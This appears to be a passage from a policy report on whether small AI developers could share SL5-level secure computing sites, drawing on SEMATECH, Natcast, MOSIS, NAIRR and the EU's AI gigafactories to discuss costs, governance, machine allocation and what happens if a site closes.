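The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), connects researchers, teachers and students with computing, data and software that other organisations own. Its pilot began in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. NSF counts more than 25 private partners. An NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot kept running after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

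In 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a lasting service. That is $7 million a year, compared with the $100 million a year SEMATECH received from the Pentagon in its early years. The award pays for management and coordination but not infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

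Commercial developers would get only limited access even if Congress made NAIRR permanent. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) records that the committee has approved a bill to do so, though there is no sign that it has become law. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, a small company could apply only if it had already received federal funding, such as a small-business research grant, so a start-up funded entirely by private investors wouldn't qualify. Users would get some computing free and pay for the rest at cost.

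Other federal programmes have more money but similar aims. NSF is setting up regional AI hubs, starting with ten, under a $100 million programme (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The Energy Department's Genesis Mission applies AI and supercomputers to science. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments, 278 projects and a consortium of over 340 members, 157 of them private companies. The projects address problems such as chronic disease and the reliability of the power grid. A company can contribute to them, but contributing doesn't give it a protected place to train its own commercial model.

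### Which parts of protection can developers share?

Developers could share a good deal of SL5 protection without sharing a building.

| Protection | What developers could share | What each would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded buildings | Designs and construction standards, or the building itself | Protected space for its own machines |
| Vetted staff | Screening methods, guards and operators | Screening of its own researchers |
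| Hardware checks | Tests of processors and joint demands on suppliers | Enough processors that pass |
| Monitoring | Intelligence about attackers, alarms and practice attacks | Oversight of its own code and employees |

Thiergart and colleagues adapt their building requirements from the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with shielding against stray radio signals, and wireless devices are banned. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset. That favours a purpose-built site over ten developers each trying to make separate upgrades.

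Vetting staff is harder for private companies. Only the most thoroughly vetted people could enter the protected areas without an escort, and they would always have to go in pairs. The task force isn't sure that private background checks can be good enough against a foreign state, and it asks whether the government will have to help. Mitch and colleagues suggest extending government screening programmes, such as those for transport workers, to AI developers.

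Hardware checks rely on "attestation", in which a processor proves cryptographically what it is and what software it is running before anyone sends it secret data. Current processors don't meet the SL5 requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial processors generally aren't designed to resist physical attack.

Monitoring includes practice attacks by "red teams", experts who try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Nevo wants the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the CIA to carry out such attacks every quarter on strategically important AI systems. No small company could hire an equivalent team, but one government team could test several developers in turn.

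### Sharing methods, as SEMATECH did

The task force behind the SL5 standard is the closest thing in AI to SEMATECH. Since March 2025, it has brought together about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from competing AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. It thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists chip providers among the participants.

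Developing a standard for guarding model weights is precompetitive, as SEMATECH's tests of etching machines were. Developers can agree on how to guard the weights without revealing how they trained the model, and they can all use the standard at once.

The task force may be most useful in dealing with suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in processors take years to develop, so buyers have to state their needs while a chip is still being designed. A small developer has little influence over a supplier like Nvidia. An agreed list of security requirements could help, much as SEMATECH's ranking of chip makers' requests helped Silicon Valley Group. Suppliers would have more reason to act on such a list than on a request from one small customer.

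SEMATECH's history also suggests a risk for suppliers. The task force aims to give developers the option of reaching SL5 within six months of deciding to. If developers never use that option, suppliers that designed hardware for SL5 may lose money, as equipment makers did when the agreed date for larger wafers slipped.

Public standards could spread these methods more widely than SEMATECH initially spread its own. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards weren't designed for AI training. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) looks for the gaps and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links the draft to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) includes sessions on the SL5 standard and RAND's work on a Level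 3 standard. Any developer can read such documents immediately, without paying dues. But the government has withheld some of its techniques for preventing tampering, so public standards may leave out some of the best methods.

There is reason to expect less from shared secure AI compute than from SEMATECH. Chip makers profited directly from better machines, whereas much of the benefit of guarding a dangerous model goes to other people. Mitch and colleagues considered an industry consortium that would certify its members' security. They expected companies to have only weak reasons to join, and the consortium to set fairly lenient requirements to keep its members.

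The other reason is that an SL5 standard is of little use to a small developer that can't afford an SL5 building, just as SEMATECH's methods were mostly useless to a company without a fab. Common methods would lower the cost of designing the defences, but the developer would still have to build and staff them.

### Why a shared site is harder

A shared site would address that cost, but unlike SEMATECH, it would also have to provide a resource that tenants use up. If one tenant uses a processor for an hour, no other tenant can have that hour, whereas a SEMATECH report on how to set up a machine could help all 14 members at once.

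Sharing therefore reduces what each developer pays for protection, but not what it pays for processors. Suppose ten small developers each spend $200 million on 5,000 processors (about $40,000 each, in line with *Sovereign by necessity?*), and that protecting a site costs $1 billion however many tenants it has. A developer on its own would pay $1.2 billion. At a shared site it would pay $300 million, or 75% less. If protection costs only $50 million, the developer's bill falls from $250 million to $205 million, or 18% less. Nevo's estimate doesn't separate protection from computing, so nobody can tell from published figures which example is more realistic.

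Tenants would also bring their most valuable secrets to a shared site. SEMATECH's members kept their product designs to themselves, but AI tenants would use the site to train the products they compete on. In this respect, a shared site is more like a foundry, or like the "digital chambers" in which Natcast planned to let rival chip designers work.

The technology for keeping tenants apart is partly ready. Anthropic has described how a system can isolate a customer's data and model in hardware, prove what software is running, and limit what the operator's staff can access. Current processors still have gaps, which matter more in a shared building because each tenant has to trust the host and the other tenants as well as its own employees.

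Employees may be the bigger problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to train. These can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so they are harder to guard than weights on a server. They are also worth stealing, because between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. SEMATECH wanted engineers from rival companies to mix, because that was how members learned. A secured AI site would have to keep rival tenants' employees apart, by having them work remotely through guarded connections or giving each tenant its own area.

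Housing several developers in one facility also makes that facility a more attractive target. If a state would spend $1 billion to steal one model, a break-in that yielded ten for the same amount would cost it $100 million per model. Strong barriers between tenants would reduce this risk, but a corrupt guard or a flaw in the shared hardware could defeat all of them at once.

A government host might worry some tenants too. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require developers of the most capable models to give the NSA access to them, including their weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill isn't about shared computing, but if it became law, tenants might find it harder to trust a government host to leave their models alone.

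### Ageing processors and the scale of AI spending

AI processors lose their competitive value within a few years, which makes delay expensive. If the processors for the ten developers cost $2 billion and stayed competitive for five years, each idle year would waste $400 million. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. Many of the tests planned at Natcast's prototyping plant could have used a slightly dated process, but dated processors are much less useful to a developer trying to match the best models.

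The building would last longer than the processors inside it. Shielded walls, guards and vetted operators can protect successive generations of processors, although new machines may need more power and cooling. That makes a site's security a safer long-term public investment than its computing hardware.

SEMATECH's budget is also a poor guide to how much computing the government could provide. It was roughly $200 million a year, about a tenth of what six of its members together spent on research in 1991. Allowing for inflation, that would be around $500 million a year today. At that rate, the government would need about eight years to pay for 100,000 processors, and the first ones would be out of date by the time the last arrived. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, though not all of it is for AI, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828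 billion AI capex spending spree*.

A site for smaller developers wouldn't need to match Amazon. The ten developers in the example would need 50,000 processors between them, and they could pay for these themselves. Even with cheaper security, they would still have far less computing power than the largest developers. Money on SEMATECH's scale would achieve much more if the government spent it on standards, hardware tests, staff screening and red teams.

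### Matching the proposals to the precedents

| Proposal or programme | What users share | Closest chip precedent | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force's standard | Security methods | SEMATECH | More of the benefit goes to outsiders |
| Nevo's pilot sites | A place to test defences | SEMATECH's fab | The pilots would also run sensitive models for the government |
| Nevo's full-scale sites | Protected buildings and computing | Natcast's planned plants | Much higher cost, and tenants' products are inside |
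| NAIRR | Computing that others own | MOSIS | Mostly for open research, without SL5 protection |

Natcast never opened a plant, which makes it an awkward precedent for Nevo's full-scale sites. Its plans show what a shared facility might offer small firms, but there is no evidence of whether those firms would have used it or whether large firms would have crowded them out.

MOSIS served small users for years. The government could copy it by renting protected computing capacity and dividing it among small developers, but there is nothing suitable to rent. Commercial fabs already existed when MOSIS started, whereas Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

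A large cloud company might eventually build a shared secure compute facility. Cloud companies already rent processors to many developers, much as a foundry sells wafers to many chip designers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, whereas the foundry TSMC doesn't design chips that compete with its customers'.

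## How could shared AI compute guard against capture and loss of funding?

A shared secure site would need its largest tenants' money and political support, but those tenants would be best placed to steer it toward their own needs. If it relied on the government instead, small developers would risk a sudden closure like Natcast's. The most useful protections are probably machine time reserved for smaller developers, public money to cover their discount, and a prepaid plan to move their models if the site closes.

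The EU already has detailed rules for a similar project, "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing sites that it wants companies to build for developing and running AI models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets out who pays for them, who gets machine time and which decisions public authorities can block. It calls for secure access but sets no standard like SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, so it is a better guide to sharing compute than to securing it.

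### What could the largest tenant demand?

Suppose three developers, with yearly revenues of $0.5 billion, $5 billion and $50 billion, share a site that costs $500 million a year to protect. Suppose also that each would pay the same $500 million a year to protect a site of its own. These figures are illustrative and exclude the cost of processors.

| Arrangement | Developer earning $0.5 billion | Developer earning $5 billion | Developer earning $50 billion | Government |
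|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $167 million (33%) | $167 million (3.3%) | $167 million (0.3%) | Nothing |
| In proportion to revenue | $4.5 million (0.9%) | $45 million (0.9%) | $450 million (0.9%) | Nothing |
| In proportion, but the largest pays at most $250 million | $23 million (4.5%) | $227 million (4.5%) | $250 million (0.5%) | Nothing |
| The same cap, with the government paying the difference | $4.5 million (0.9%) | $45 million (0.9%) | $250 million (0.5%) | $200 million |

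Equal shares suit the largest developer best, but they would take a third of the smallest one's revenue. Proportional shares help the two smaller developers but leave the largest with little reason to stay. The largest developer would save only $50 million a year compared with building its own site, and it would have to work alongside two rivals in a building it doesn't control.

If the largest developer left, it would lose that $50 million, but the other two would lose $450 million because they would have to cover the whole bill. The largest developer could therefore demand a veto over the site's rules or priority access to the machines, and the others might lose less by agreeing than by letting it leave.

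A cap weakens this threat. With its fee limited to $250 million, the largest developer would lose $250 million by leaving, and so would the other two. But someone has to cover the reduction in its bill. If the other tenants do, they pay nine times the largest developer's rate, and the middle developer is $182 million a year worse off than under proportional shares. SEMATECH's cap on dues had a similar but milder effect.

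If the government pays the difference instead, the smaller developers keep their low rate, but $200 million a year of public money would go toward cutting the richest tenant's bill. That might still cost the government less than letting the largest tenant leave, because keeping the other two at the same rate would then cost it $450 million.

Revenue is also an imperfect basis for fees, even if the host follows Natcast and counts a parent company's revenue. An AI start-up that has raised billions but sold little would pay almost nothing. A fee based on what each developer spends on computing would be harder to avoid, though developers might not want to disclose that figure.

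### Who decides how the site works?

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations that control computing also set the agenda for what gets built. At a secured site, they could do this through technical requirements. For instance, if the security checks worked only with the largest tenant's preferred processors, a smaller developer would have to rewrite its software or stay out.

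*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study of public computing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends independent advisory bodies that include academics, civil society groups and smaller companies. It also recommends published criteria for funding decisions and a waiting period before officials can take jobs with companies they have overseen. SEMATECH's choice of research and the make-up of Natcast's technical board both give some reason for these safeguards.

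According to *AI Security Priorities*, a few leading developers hold much of the most security-critical knowledge, which is the argument against keeping large developers at a distance. Independent experts may also have interests of their own. As the paper's disclosure statement acknowledges, three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells the kind of security testing and auditing the paper recommends.

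A sensible arrangement would let the companies' engineers propose and test requirements but have a public body make the decisions. The EU does something similar for its gigafactories, where the companies run the site but a body of public officials must approve any significant change in its purpose or control. Extra conflict-of-interest rules apply if a supplier belongs to the group running the site. Users have no seat on the public body, but a site meant for small developers should probably give them one.

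All tenants would need to meet the same minimum level of security, because an attacker could use the weakest one to reach the others. The choice of processors and software could be more flexible.

### How should tenants divide the machines?

Charging tenants in proportion to revenue has an awkward result if the site also allocates processors in proportion to their fees. With 50,000 processors, the largest of the three developers would get about 45,000 and the smallest about 450.

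The EU also ties machine time to funding, but it uses public money to buy time for smaller users. It can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the countries involved must at least match its contribution. If both pay 17%, public authorities control 34% of the machine time. Small and fast-growing companies can use the EU's share for free for their own innovation work. The programme's governing board must monitor who uses that share and correct any serious imbalance.

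An American site could likewise reserve time for smaller developers and limit how much any one tenant could book. Natcast's plan included neither measure. The drawback is that reserved time might go unused. If nobody used 15,000 reserved processors costing $40,000 each, the site would lose about $120 million a year over their five-year life. Lending spare time to other tenants would reduce the loss, provided they used it for jobs that could stop at short notice.

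Someone would still have to choose among the small developers. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that in public computing schemes, the people who write the allocation rules replace investors as the gatekeepers. Those people will struggle to find a rule that everybody accepts. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of shared research computing, found that different people took "fair" to mean scientific merit, proportionality to funding, equal access or fit with national priorities.

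The same study describes DiRAC, a British supercomputing service for researchers, where expert reviewers award credits for processor time. The credits expire every quarter, and projects that use too little of their allowance face a further review. Expiring credits would stop AI developers from hoarding time, though a long training run might need credits that lasted more than a quarter. Expert review would be a bigger problem, because many of the people qualified to judge a training plan work for competitors. Reviewers from universities or government laboratories could assess the plans under strict confidentiality, but probably more slowly.

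Small tests shouldn't have to go through the same process as large training runs. The EU's existing AI Factories, which are smaller than the planned gigafactories, have separate routes for jobs of different sizes, from small experiments to very large workloads, according to the OECD.

### Should outsiders be able to buy access?

SEMATECH at first made non-members wait for new machines, whereas MOSIS sold places on its shared wafers to commercial customers. A secured site could follow MOSIS by publishing its prices and renting to any developer that passed a security test.

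Members might then see little reason to commit for years when outsiders could buy the same service by the month. A discount for long commitments would give them a reason without excluding anyone.

Security is a stronger reason to limit access. Each new tenant brings employees, software and suppliers that an attacker could exploit. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that close work between AI companies and government laboratories creates more openings for cyberattacks, especially when some partners have weaker practices than others. A site might therefore have to refuse some small developers. To keep existing tenants from using security as an excuse to exclude rivals, someone other than the tenants should assess applicants' security, and rejected applicants should be able to appeal.

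### What if the leading developers stay away?

Rules that protect small developers could keep large ones from joining. Large developers can afford to build their own sites. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that AI companies could reach SL4 with their own money in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five. The leading developers could therefore have their own well-protected sites before a shared SL5 site opened.

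The shared site would then depend on start-ups, which sometimes fail and have little influence in Congress. It might also stay too small to be useful. Lawfare makes this criticism of America's existing public computing programmes, nearly all of which are too small to meet large universities' needs.

Europe's gigafactories may be having trouble attracting companies with enough money. Each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and companies must find most of that themselves. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed. By late October the EU had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), though bidders may simply have needed more time.

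A shared compute programme could keep the leading developers involved by offering them services instead of space. They could pay into a programme that tested processors, vetted staff and arranged practice attacks by government experts, while smaller developers also rented space at the shared site. The large companies would then have a reason to defend the programme's budget but little control over the site. However, they might lobby only for the services and let the site close.

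The government could also be a major customer. The EU can promise to buy machine time instead of contributing to construction costs. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a sceptical commentary, describes this as using public money to guarantee demand. American agencies that need to run sensitive models would give a secured site steady income. But if they became its most important users, start-ups might get only the time the agencies didn't want.

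### Legal authority, operators and matching funds

The Justice Department's opinion on Natcast is a good reason to get specific authorisation from Congress before setting up a shared site. The EU took this precaution with its gigafactories. It amended its rules before inviting bids because, according to the regulation's preamble, the existing ones weren't sufficient. In June 2026, the US House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the federal AI standards office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

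Legislation takes time, and a detailed law could lock in a design before anyone knows whether it works. A legal duty also offers limited protection, since the duty to establish the NSTC didn't save Natcast. A law for shared AI compute would be more useful if it also specified who was entitled to use the site and what would happen to tenants if it closed.

Congress could authorise an agency to hire an existing operator instead of creating a corporation. NSF did this with NAIRR, its shared resource for researchers, by choosing established university supercomputer centres in San Diego and Austin. These centres already have staff and other sources of income, so they could survive the loss of one programme. However, they mainly serve open research and may have little experience of keeping out a hostile state. The Energy Department's laboratories have more of this experience because they guard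 nuclear secrets, and *AI Security Priorities* considers them a natural place to start.

SEMATECH's history supports asking members to match public money, since its members could carry on when the subsidy ended. But small developers can contribute very little. In the three-developer example, the government's $200 million keeps the smaller developers' fees at 0.9% of revenue. If the government stopped paying and the cap stayed in place, those fees would rise fivefold, which might force the smallest tenants to leave even if the site survived.

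The same problem affects any plan to replace public money with user fees. A host pressed to switch faster than imec did would have good reason to favour its biggest customers. It would be better to charge tenants the full cost of processors from the start and keep subsidising protection, which also benefits outsiders.

### How hard should it be to cancel?

*AI Security Priorities* recommends commitments that can survive a change of administration, and cites a RAND analysis which found that government partnerships with industry often have contracts lasting more than 20 years. Davies and Vipra suggest ten-year budgets. They point to Britain, where the government angered researchers and companies by pausing a supercomputer project worth about £900 million, then soon made a new commitment to public computing.

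Commerce's objection that elected officials had too little control over Natcast would apply even more strongly to a 20-year contract in a field that changes as fast as AI. Being able to change course also has practical value. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer used only general-purpose processors, which turned out to be poorly suited to AI. India dropped a plan for a single public cluster of 10,000 AI processors and decided to subsidise companies' computing instead.

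To reconcile these aims, a new government should be able to end the programme but not abandon its tenants. It could cancel for any reason if it gave, say, a year's notice and kept the site secure until the tenants had left. At $500 million a year, this promise would be expensive, but far less so than guaranteeing ten years of funding. Regular reviews would let officials change the programme without closing it. Davies and Vipra propose technical reviews every year and broader ones every three to five years.

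These terms would need to be in the law as well as in the contract, since contractual limits on termination didn't protect Natcast.

### Moving models out of a closing site

If a secure AI host closed, its tenants would have to move their model weights and unfinished training runs, perhaps to places with much weaker security. The move could expose valuable models to theft, a risk that Natcast's closure did not pose.

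Good security makes the move harder, because the draft SL5 design deliberately limits the speed of the connection out of an enclave. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it out at an illustrative speed of one million bits a second would take about six months. The saved state of an unfinished training run can be several times larger, because it also includes the data that the training software uses to adjust each parameter.

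The host would therefore have to install a faster connection, which would remove one of the main defences, or send encrypted drives under guard. The people doing this work would be about to lose their jobs, and some of them would know how the defences worked. Bonuses for staying until the end would help, and so would a rule that no one person could release a drive or its encryption key.

A year's notice would give most tenants time to finish or pause their training and prepare another site. The SL5 task force hopes a well-prepared developer will need six months to reach SL5, but small developers may also have to raise money before they can move.

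The reserve fund has to be set up in advance, since a government that is cancelling a programme may not want to pay for an orderly ending. A 5% charge on top of the example site's $500 million budget would raise $25 million a year. After five years, the fund would cover only three months of protection, so the government would probably have to put in a large sum at the start. An independent trustee should hold the money so that neither the agency nor the operator can take it. Critics could reasonably object that the money might have bought processors instead.

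The most difficult part is finding a secure place for tenants to go. A second shared site would duplicate the cost that sharing was meant to save. A government vault would be cheaper, storing encrypted models without running them while the tenants kept the keys. This would protect the weights, but a developer that couldn't run its model would soon lose its customers. Two hosts could also agree to take each other's tenants in an emergency, if both had spare machines.

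Tenants can't resume work quickly if their software runs only on the old site's equipment. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends open standards and computing jobs that can move between systems. Davies and Vipra report that portable software helped the Energy Department move between several generations of supercomputer. Specialised security hardware could make software less portable at an SL5 site.

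The EU's rules deal with only part of this problem. Each gigafactory agreement lasts at least five years and can include terms for phasing out the site. The companies running the site generally pay if they decommission it. But the regulation doesn't require a reserve fund or a plan for moving users' models.

A host also needs rules for tenants that fail. A bankrupt developer's creditors might want to sell its model to the highest bidder, whether or not the buyer could protect it. The lease could require any buyer to meet the same security standard, and it should say who can order a dangerous model deleted if no buyer qualifies.

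### Vouchers, grants and security standards

A government could avoid many of these problems by giving developers vouchers to rent computing from private companies instead of building a shared site. Some Chinese cities use vouchers to cut start-ups' computing costs by 40% to 50%. Davies and Vipra point out that vouchers also spare officials from choosing the hardware. However, vouchers could simply subsidise large cloud companies, and India's requirements for approved suppliers favour established firms. Vouchers can't yet buy SL5 protection because no cloud company offers it, but they could help small developers pay for SL3 or SL4.

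Grants would let developers secure their own sites. If each site cost $500 million a year to protect, protecting one site for each of ten developers would cost $5 billion a year. Grants make more sense if only one or two small developers have models that a foreign state would go to great lengths to steal.

Security standards cost the government much less. Mitch and colleagues judge that, of the four approaches they compare, mandatory standards would give the most protection but also burden companies the most. A milder version would apply only to developers that sell to the federal government, with stricter rules for more sensitive uses. Neither version would make protection cheaper for a small firm. But a standard could let developers comply by renting space from a certified host, which would give cloud companies a reason to build secure sites.

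The government could also begin with a small site for running finished models, which RAND thinks is possible with existing technology. If the site closed, there would be no unfinished training runs to move, and officials would have learned how many small developers wanted to use it. Those developers would still need somewhere to train their models.
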